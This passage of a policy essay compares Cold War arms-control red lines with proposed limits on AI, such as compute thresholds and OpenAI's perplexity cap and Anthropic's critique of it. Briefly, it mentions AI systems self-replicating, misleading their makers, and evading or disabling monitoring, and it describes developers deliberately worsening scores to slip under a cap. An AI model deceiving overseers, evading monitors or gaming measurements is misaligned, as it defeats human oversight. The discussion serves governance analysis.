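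In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that it needed a correction, then recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine describe the reasoning as cautious, because a low correction made it unlikely that an illegal test would pass as legal, though it also made a legal test near the limit much more likely to look illegal. Evernden and Marsh were more critical. They put the chosen correction at 0.2 and the true one at 0.35 or more, and wrote that officials had decreed the lower value "by bureaucratic fiat".

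From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection* reports that the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes found the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons, while those who alleged cheating put them between 260 and 800.

The accusers had some evidence. The magnitudes of the largest tests at Semipalatinsk rose about two years after the limit took effect, which could mean that the Soviet Union had first obeyed the limit and then stopped, or that it had moved its biggest tests there from the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated that five large Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotons. They suspected a small error in the seismology and said that testing at 175 kilotons instead of the permitted 150 would have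 brought no technical advantage.

Random error could also explain why some Soviet tests appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. If a country often tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates for those tests should come out above the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about ten Soviet tests, out of more than 200, with best estimates over the limit under a low correction. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it.

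Officials also misused the margin of error. American estimates were uncertain by a "factor of two", so 95% of the measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion should fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 might really have been as large as 300, and called this a gap that Moscow could exploit. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of being measured above 600, and a cheating state could not choose which error would occur. In 1988 the director of the US arms control agency explained the finding of "likely" violations by saying that Washington could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, which amounts to treating a lack of proof of innocence as evidence of guilt.

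The United States could get better data only by ratifying a treaty it said it could not verify. The original protocol required both sides to exchange the yields of past explosions at each test area when they ratified the treaty, so that each could calibrate its formula. The Senate held back partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, and the two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

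In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, persuaded the Soviet Academy of Sciences to let it put three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. Members of Congress proposed adding 12 official stations. The White House refused, though it also complained that seismologists had no hard data from inside the Soviet Union.

Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the dispute to delay a complete test ban, which both administrations opposed. The two are not neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their article is not fully independent of that study. But the Lawrence Livermore laboratory also found the Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit, and this evidence is the hardest to dismiss because the laboratory designs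 American nuclear weapons and had strong reasons to want testing to continue.

### The joint experiments and the 1990 protocol

The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismometers with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians hang an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. The shock wave from the blast crushes the cable, and technicians use the rate at which it shortens to work out the wave's speed and then the yield. The administration claimed the method would be accurate to within about 30%, but an error of one metre in the distance to the device could shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

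In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. At the American site, in Nevada, the CORRTEX method gave readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation of the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, matching the planned yield. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the limit, and it was probably right, because the CORRTEX readings were within the method's stated error. When the test was their own, American officials readily accepted that a reading above the limit did not prove a violation.

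Soviet help in calibrating the formula suggested that the Soviets had not been cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a calibrated formula can be applied to old recordings as well as new ones, so a government that had been cheating since 1978 would have risked exposing itself by helping the Americans produce one.

The 1990 protocol was much more intrusive than the original. For any test planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could bring its own equipment to the site or take readings at designated seismic stations inside the testing country. Above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to study the rock and the conditions of the test. If a country held too few large tests, the other side still had the right to measure one or two of that country's biggest tests each year to keep its own methods calibrated. A joint commission would handle disputes.

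In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped alleging "likely" violations and reported only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The treaty finally entered into force on 11 December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. It also restricted the large radars that such a defence would need. Each country could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. Large radars take years to build, so one that broke this rule would give warning long before the country had a working defence.

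In July 1983 the United States detected a radar at Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. It was 30 storeys high and faced north-east across Soviet territory. Nobody disputed its location, but Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, a purpose exempted by the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Washington Times obtained a secret American report, described in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, which argued that the radar could not do that job.

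The ABM Treaty provided for a forum for such arguments, the Standing Consultative Commission. American and Soviet delegations met in Geneva to discuss questions of compliance, clear up ambiguous situations and exchange information voluntarily. The commission could consider a charge but had no power to rule on it. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviet side repeated its explanation that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

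According to Everard in *Arms Control Discourse*, the Standing Consultative Commission was busy under President Carter, but the Reagan administration gave it a much smaller role, and public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful talks even harder. The Soviet Union had its own complaints about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1987 it let several American congressmen inspect the unfinished radar at Krasnoyarsk, but the visit did not settle the dispute.

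Soviet officials knew their case was weak. On 24 December 1986 one of them, Vitaly Katayev, wrote in an internal note, later published by George Washington University, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward. Experts on both sides therefore agreed that the radar contradicted the treaty almost three years before their governments did.

By then both governments had more at stake than the radar. The violation had become an argument in Washington for President Reagan's missile-defence programme, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*. In Moscow, a Kremlin faction strongly opposed destroying the building. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* described the dispute as a matter of "face", because the Americans wanted a confession and the Soviets were determined not to make one.

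In August 1988, at a formal review of the ABM Treaty, the Soviet Union again refused to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that Washington threatened to declare a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty. A Soviet official suggested that the two countries run the radar together to track objects in deep space. Moscow stopped construction that October and offered to turn the station into a space research centre. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* discussed ways to let the Soviet Union save some of its investment, such as building a space facility on the site, but only if the radar was dismantled.

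Gorbachev gave way in a letter to President Bush in September 1989, promising to dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze reviewed four years of Soviet foreign policy in his *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet* (1989). He compared the station to the Egyptian pyramids in size and called it "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Demolition began the following May, according to the newspaper's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

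### What made a judgment quick or slow

| | Cuba | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Krasnoyarsk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Washington could observe | Missiles and launch sites, from the air | Seismic waves, from which analysts calculated a yield | The building, its location and the direction it faced |
| What the governments disputed | Whether the missiles were there | How large the explosions were | What the radar was for |
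| Who judged | Kennedy and his advisers | The US executive branch, against the view of many seismologists | Each government for itself, after talks in the commission |
| How long it took | Two days from the flight to the president's briefing | About 13 years from the first protests to the softer wording of 1990 | Just over six years from detection to admission |

The radar was the easiest of these things to see, yet the argument over it lasted more than six years. Photographs could not show its purpose, which was decisive because the treaty exempted radars used for space tracking. If the treaty had banned every large inland radar, the pictures from 1983 would have been enough to prove a violation, but neither government wanted to give up tracking satellites. Kennedy, by contrast, could ignore the purpose of the missiles because he had set his own line and needed nobody's consent to apply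 it.

Nobody outside the two governments had authority to settle these disputes. American officials decided whether to accuse the Soviet Union of a violation, and some of them wanted the treaty in question to fail. The Soviet officials who denied the accusations were protecting a project or their government's reputation. The Reagan administration pressed the charges about the radar and the explosions during the same years, and a third country without its own seismologists would have had little basis for believing one charge and doubting the other.

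The slow disputes did less damage than they might have because neither side was in a hurry. The Soviet Union never finished the Krasnoyarsk radar, and both countries said throughout that they were observing the 150-kiloton limit. In October 1962, by contrast, Kennedy's analysts expected the missiles in Cuba to be ready to fire within weeks.

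## Why do some red lines hold and others fail?

A government may be able to detect a violation and still fail to prevent it. Moscow crossed Kennedy's line in Cuba even though photographs could expose the violation, while Moscow and Washington both seem to have kept roughly to the 150-kiloton limit, which was much harder to monitor. Where governments draw their lines and how they word them may explain part of the difference. Scholars of this question usually start from the work of the American economist Thomas Schelling.

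### Why rivals settle on obvious limits

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes a small experiment. Schelling asked people in Connecticut where they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. More than half named the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon as the time. The station stood out, and each person expected the other to think of it too, even though it had no special merit as a meeting place.

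Schelling thought that enemies limit their wars in much the same way. They often cannot negotiate, so each looks for a stopping place that the other will also recognise, such as a river or a national border. During the Korean War, American bombers mostly stayed on the Korean side of the Yalu river, and China did not attack American bases in Japan.

The line between "none" and "some" is another conspicuous stopping place. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces a passage from Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) about poison gas, which armies did not use against each other in Europe during the Second World War. Schelling argued that "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous", while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. The European powers had signed a treaty against gas in 1925, but Schelling thought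 it only gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to, and that nothing but the fear of retaliation in kind enforced it.

"No nuclear use" is easier to hold than "only small nuclear weapons." Suppose two armies tacitly accept weapons of up to one kiloton. They could just as well have settled on two, so if one army uses a two-kiloton weapon, the other has no obvious point at which to insist on a limit. It would also have to measure the explosion's yield in the middle of a war, when Washington and Moscow could not agree about yields in peacetime. With a rule of "no nuclear use," both armies would only need to know whether a nuclear explosion had happened, which they could establish much sooner.

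Nothing in physics requires a red line between nuclear and conventional weapons. By 1961 the US Army had a nuclear warhead, the Davy Crockett, with a yield of only ten or twenty tons of TNT, not far above the largest conventional bombs of the Second World War. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recounts how Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the distinction false and told colleagues in 1953 that they must "remove the taboo". A few weeks later President Eisenhower approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", but neither Dulles's argument nor the policy led to their use.

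A newspaper article by Schelling (2005) lists later wars in which leaders did not use nuclear weapons. Israel did not use them in 1973, even though the Egyptian troops who had crossed the Suez Canal had no civilians near them. Britain did not use them in the Falklands, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. None of their opponents had nuclear weapons, so fear of direct retaliation cannot fully explain the restraint, though the nuclear-armed Soviet Union backed Egypt.

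The tradition may be weaker than this record suggests. In survey experiments that Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2013, Americans became much more willing to support a nuclear strike as its military advantage over a conventional one grew. Leaders may have held back partly because nuclear strikes seldom offered that advantage.

The 150-kiloton limit is harder to explain with Schelling's argument, because the number was arbitrary. But keeping to it hardly hindered the American weapons programme, and a conspicuous limit probably matters most when one side has a strong reason to exceed it.

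### Small steps and sudden grabs

A line also needs a believable response. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had to work out whether it was worth it. Going to war over Poland, by contrast, was a matter of policy, and an enemy could hope that Britain would reconsider. A government can make a doubtful threat more believable by putting itself in a position where it could hardly avoid acting. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet army, but an attack that killed those soldiers would have made war very difficult to avoid.

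A rival can get around even a believable threat by moving in small steps. Schelling's example is a child whose parent has told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades in little by little. No step seems much worse than the last, and the parent ends up calling to him not to swim out of sight.

Diplomats call this "salami tactics". *Salami Tactics* (2021) models when a government would choose this approach and finds it more attractive under five conditions: retaliating would do the victim serious harm, the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain, the seizure is easy, the aggressor can calm fears that it will take more, and there is more to take. The fifth condition makes the fourth harder to meet, because a victim who can see what else is available has good reason to doubt the aggressor's reassurances.

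States use the tactic less often than its reputation suggests, at least to take land in peacetime. In their work on nuclear red lines, Altman and Miller found only seven sets of cases since 1918 that resemble it, including Germany in the 1930s, the Himalayan border between India and China, and the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea.

A single grab is much more common. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, calls this a fait accompli, in which a state takes a limited gain without permission and counts on the victim to accept the loss rather than escalate. Altman sees a crisis as a contest in which one side sets red lines and the other tries to take as much as possible without openly crossing them, whereas the older theory held that states win crises by convincing each other that they are willing to fight.

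He tested this by comparing every territorial seizure of this kind since 1918 with the cases where a state gave up land under threat. In a 2017 article, he counted 112 seizures and only 13 successful public threats. In his dissertation, he found that two-thirds of the seizures were in what he calls grey areas, either islands lying awkwardly between two countries or places where the border was unclear.

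That proportion does not by itself show that unclear borders cause seizures, because states also tend to quarrel over small, remote places, where land is easy to seize and the victim may not think it worth a war. In War on the Rocks, the analyst Michael Kofman praises Altman's work but notes that most of the cases involve small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration of mountains. They are therefore a poor guide to what a state would do when the prize was very large.

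Altman has since extended the data in his book *Taking Territory*, which uses 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the summary on Sanctum Books. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) describes the book's main finding, that large conquests have become rarer while small seizures have continued. In slides for a military audience at NSI (2018), Altman warned that "a clear declaratory policy is no panacea" and said that soldiers stationed as a tripwire, as in West Berlin, were often the best deterrent. But he added that stationing them could provoke the other side.

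### Four weaknesses

Altman and Miller identify four weaknesses that a rival can exploit in a red line. All four have appeared in the histories of nuclear programmes.

A line is **arbitrary** if nothing obvious distinguishes it from nearby alternatives. The isotope that bombs need makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and weapons designers usually want about 90%. Governments have often drawn a line at 20%, but uranium enriched to 21% is hardly more dangerous than uranium at 19%. Such a line is easy to push back a little at a time.

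An **imprecise** line leaves people unsure which acts would cross it. Israel promised in the 1960s that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In November 1968 American officials asked Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what this meant, and learned that he did not consider a weapon "introduced" if Israel had neither tested nor announced it. By then Israel probably had a nuclear weapon or was very close to having one.

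If a line is **incomplete**, a state can avoid crossing it and still get what the line was meant to deny. A line against nuclear tests has this problem. Seismometers usually detect a test, but South Africa built six bombs without openly testing any. A line against reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, is also incomplete, because a country can make a bomb from enriched uranium instead.

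A red line is **unverifiable** if other governments cannot confirm that it has been crossed, or cannot confirm it in time. They may struggle to find a small centrifuge plant, and it is even harder to know whether engineers have assembled a weapon. Even with decades of hindsight, scholars disagree about what some states did. Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan are listed in one standard dataset as having pursued nuclear weapons, but in another as having only explored the idea.

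Fixing one weakness often makes another worse. A government that wants a line it can verify may draw it at a nuclear test, but could then find out about the bomb too late to stop it. Forbidding enrichment plants would leave more time to respond, but would also restrict countries that only want fuel for power stations. Altman and Miller treat the weaknesses as matters of degree, and caution that a state may cross a weak line for reasons other than its weakness.

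### Clear lines and vague ones

Scholars disagree most about imprecision, because some governments are vague on purpose. A rival who has to guess where the line is may guess wrong. Singh (2012), in *Defining Our Red Lines*, argued for clarity when Iran was perhaps two to four months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. He wrote that well-defined lines help diplomacy and prevent wars, and did not accept that they automatically lead to war.

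People who hold this view often cite Secretary of State Dean Acheson's January 1950 speech, in which he left South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. North Korea invaded that June, and the United States fought after all. The example is weaker than it looks, because North Korea's leaders were already asking Moscow to support an invasion before the speech.

But a precise line may show a rival how much it can get away with. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that the effort to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on measurable limits and too little on what Iran wanted. In September 2012, Netanyahu drew a line that analysts took to mean about 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Iran stayed below that amount, partly by converting some of its stock into another form, and meanwhile installed about a thousand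 more advanced centrifuges. Netanyahu could fairly say that Iran had respected the line, but Iran could now enrich uranium faster. Still, the line may have held Iran back long enough for negotiators to reach the interim agreement of November 2013, which stopped enrichment to 20%.

Vague threats are also thought to be less damaging to abandon. Sagan has described a "commitment trap", in which a leader makes a clear threat to deter an attack and then feels bound to carry it out when deterrence fails. In survey experiments by the political scientist Michael Tomz, Americans thought worse of a president who threatened to intervene and backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start.

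Part of the dispute goes away if governments treat the demand and the punishment separately. Tertrais, a French strategist, argues in *Drawing Red Lines Right* (2014) that a government should at least avoid being vague about both at once. Altman thinks the most useful combination is often a clear demand with an unclear punishment, as in Kennedy's warning about "the gravest issues". Some statistical evidence supports this. Clifton Morgan and colleagues collected data on threats of economic sanctions between 1971 and 2000. About 74% of the threats were specific about the demand and 47% about the punishment, and those with specific demands succeeded more often. But this may be because governments are more specific when they ask for something modest.

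This advice suits threats better than it suits a mutual-restraint trigger. A government making a threat may gain from keeping its rival guessing about the response, but two governments that have agreed to stop together each need to know what the other will do. Negotiators also have a reason to be vague that a government acting alone does not, because an unclear term lets both sides sign. That vagueness may cause trouble later. Virginia Page Fortna studied ceasefires after wars between states and found that peace lasted longer where the agreements included practical arrangements such as demilitarised zones and joint commissions to handle disputes.

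### Syria, 2012 to 2013

On 20 August 2012, a reporter asked Obama about Syria's chemical weapons. He replied that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would cross a red line and change his calculus, and he promised "enormous consequences". He did not say how many weapons would cross the line or whether the consequences would be military, the kind of vagueness that Tertrais later advised against.

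The first reported attacks were small. In April 2013 the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin. Obama asked for more evidence. By June the agencies had high confidence and estimated that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and the Obama administration promised the rebels more military support. President Bashar al-Assad's government may have concluded that small attacks would not bring air strikes, but no public document shows that it did.

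Some critics thought the red line on chemical weapons in Syria was in the wrong place. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) pointed out that the war had already killed about as many people as the Nagasaki bomb did immediately, and questioned whether the means of killing should matter more than the number of dead. If the aim was to protect Syrian civilians, a line that covered only chemical weapons was badly incomplete. It made more sense as a defence of the long-standing, conspicuous limit on the use of gas.

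On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The US government estimated 1,429 deaths, though some other early estimates were much lower. Obama prepared to strike, but on 29 August the British parliament voted against taking part. Two days later Obama announced that he would first ask Congress for approval, and he might well have lost the vote. World Politics Review's *The Realist Prism* had argued, in response to earlier reports of sarin use, that American red lines could not force action without a consensus behind them. *The Thick Red Line* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2017) leaves open whether American policy was wise but calls its execution "bungled" and says it needlessly damaged relations with France, which had been ready to join the attack.

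The disarmament deal began almost by accident. On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry said that Assad could avoid an attack by giving up all his chemical weapons within a week, but that this would not happen. Russia took up the idea the same day and agreed on a plan with the United States within a week. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014. Air strikes would almost certainly have removed less, since American officials did not plan to bomb the stockpiles and risk spreading the poison.

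Altman argues that a violation opens a short "window of credibility". The violator has just done what the other side threatened to punish, so it has good reason to be afraid, and the other side can offer to hold back in exchange for a concession. On this account, Obama's threat failed to deter the attack but then helped to remove most of Syria's chemical arsenal.

Chemical attacks continued despite the deal. Syrian forces turned to chlorine, which the deal had not removed. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that countries may legally own but may not use as a weapon. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, so Syria must have hidden some of its stock or made more. Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted 336 chemical attacks during the war up to early 2019. They attributed about 98% of the attacks to the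 government and found that about 90% happened after Ghouta.

Later enforcement also had limited success, so Obama's failure to strike does not fully explain this. President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. Within a year, there were new allegations of chlorine attacks in Eastern Ghouta and probably Idlib, as Tertrais (2018) reported in *Syria*. The United States, Britain and France struck again in April 2018.

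Both sides of the dispute over whether red lines should be ambiguous can find support in Syria. A precise line, such as any use of sarin, would have made it harder for Obama to put off a decision in the spring of 2013. It might also have pushed Assad towards chlorine sooner. The case counts against the claim that a vague line is less damaging to abandon. Obama's wording left him plenty of room, but his critics remembered "red line" and forgot the qualifications. Nigel Gould-Davies uses the episode in *What are Putin's red lines?* to argue that red lines are almost never fixed, because what governments say they will not accept can change quickly.

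### A checklist

Altman and Miller's four weaknesses can serve as questions about any proposed line, including one that both sides have agreed to.

| Weakness | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Is there an obvious reason to stop here and not slightly further on? | The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests |
| Imprecise | Would both sides classify a borderline act in the same way? | The word "offensive" in Kennedy's warning about Cuba |
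| Incomplete | Could a state get the forbidden result by a permitted route? | Syria gave up its declared chemicals and its forces used chlorine |
| Unverifiable | Could the other side confirm a crossing in time to respond? | American agencies took until June 2013 to reach high confidence about small sarin attacks earlier that year |

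## What could an AI red line measure?

Testing a proposed AI red line against Altman and Miller's four weaknesses requires knowing what the line would measure. The scientists and campaigners who first called for such lines mostly described the dangers and left for later how to measure them.

The statement that Western and Chinese scientists issued in Beijing in March 2024 contained five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, unduly increase their own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses, or consistently mislead their makers and regulators about whether they could do any of these things. The scientists also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, but gave no figures.

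States could argue over "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" as Washington and Moscow argued over "offensive" weapons. Even under the seemingly firmer rule on self-improvement, a company could approve a research programme once, let AI systems run it for months and claim that it had complied. The list probably mattered more politically, because senior scientists from both countries agreed on it two and a half years before their governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

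The Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves the exact limits to governments. Its organisers offer examples, including bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on mass surveillance and on systems that pass themselves off as people. They also suggest rules for the systems themselves, such as a ban on any system that can copy itself without control or that people could not switch off immediately. A government can ban a use by naming it, but it needs a way to measure what a system can do in order to limit that ability.

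### Training compute

Some laws already set thresholds for training compute. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer may argue otherwise. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* uses the California figure to decide which countries have a frontier developer, and published estimates put Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. These legal thresholds were meant to determine which developers have extra duties, such as reporting or publishing safety plans, and none of them requires developers to stop training.

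A developer can stay under such a threshold by training on less data. If it trains a model with a trillion weights on sixteen trillion word fragments instead of twenty trillion, the total drops from 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 9.6 × 10²⁵. The model then falls outside California's definition, though it would probably be almost as good. California's law counts later rounds of training towards the total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into rounds. But it can train a large model, use its answers to teach a smaller one, and argue that only the second run counts.

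Progress in algorithms is a bigger problem. Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, as the research group Epoch AI explains. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves as much after two years as a run of 8 × 10²⁶ did at the start. To keep capability from rising, two governments with a cap of 10²⁶ would have to cut it to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ over those two years.

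They could not set the schedule of cuts in advance with much confidence. Ho and colleagues estimated that the halving time was between five and fourteen months, so over two years the cap would have to fall by a factor of between 3 and 28. Their data also stop in 2023, before AI did much of the research, so progress may well be faster now.

Compute caps also miss the computation a model does after training. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in the United States, Europe, Britain and China largely assumed better AI would come from bigger training runs, just as companies were turning to "reasoning" models. These models improve their answers by doing more computation when someone asks a question. A company could keep its training run under the cap and use the spare chips for longer reasoning.

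### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure, perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and receives rewards for good results. Perplexity measures how well the first stage went, using text that the model has not seen before. Suppose the text has N pieces, and the model gave a probability of p₁ to the first piece that actually appeared, p₂ to the second, and so on. Then:

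perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

The natural logarithm of perplexity is the average of −ln p over all the pieces. Researchers call this log-perplexity, or loss. In both forms, a lower number means better prediction. Here are two invented models predicting how a sentence that begins "Ships must keep" will continue:

| Next word | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
|---|---|---|
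| to | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| the | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| agreed | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| route | 0.25 | 0.4 |

Model A's probabilities multiply to 1/256, so its perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Model B's probabilities multiply to 1/25, which gives a perplexity of about 2.24. The log-perplexities are about 1.39 for model A and 0.80 for model B.

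OpenAI also published scores for its own models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear below 0.8, and gave one recent model's score as about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 across these models, so a limit would have to be precise to the second decimal place.

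A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman offered perplexity as a shared measure and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

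In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Compared with Arden and Boral's agreement, the proposal has something to measure and something like an exit condition, but no threshold, observer or response. It is also addressed to companies, so it would restrain a rival state only if that state's government imposed the same limits.

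Perplexity captures much of the progress that a compute cap misses, because a better algorithm lowers perplexity even if the developer uses no more chips. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal capacity, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

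### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

First, loss does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model. Their losses were almost identical, but o1 scored 142.5 on a combined measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

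OpenAI's graph supports this. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexities, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and that the company's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training. Perplexity then began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3. Caputo was right about the turn away from pretraining, at least at OpenAI, but it did not last. A negotiator who chose a measure to suit the methods of 2025 would have had to reconsider it within about a year.

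The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a company could, with almost no effort, make its loss look worse without weakening its model. Most tests guard against inflated scores because developers normally want to do well, but under a cap they would want to do badly. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, however capable it is otherwise.

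Even honest companies could report scores that are not comparable, because each developer splits text into pieces in its own way. If model A's developer split the same four words into eight pieces, the probability of the whole phrase could still be 1/256, but the eighth root of 256 is 2, so the perplexity would fall from 4 to 2 even though the model predicted the phrase no better. An agreement could deal with this by requiring scores per character. It would also have to specify the test text and keep it out of every developer's training data in both countries.

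The third drawback is that an agreement limiting only pretraining will lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and said it had evidence that faulty ones had contributed to recent incidents. Lorica mentions a related worry, that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train.

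Ivanov estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on a broad capability index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a cap (with a plausible range of 35% to 75%).

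On this estimate, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov stresses that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap pushed them to work harder on whatever it didn't limit. Open models also often learn from the answers of stronger private ones, so some of their improvement could disappear if the cap held the private models back too. Half speed might still be worth having for a government that wants time for safety research, but it would not satisfy one that wants development to stop at a particular danger.

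Nobody knows which perplexity corresponds to which danger, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said of OpenAI's graph that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on its scale. Pachocki could link abilities in mathematics and hacking to scores below 0.8 because OpenAI had already built the models.

Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures, alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would cover far more of the danger. But two governments would then need a rule for cases where the measures conflict, and each could emphasise whichever measure favoured its own companies.

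### Dangerous capabilities

Capability evaluations, which AI companies already use in their safety frameworks, come much closer to measuring what governments fear. Governments could test whether a model can break into a well-defended network, guide a novice through making a pathogen, or disable its own monitoring software.

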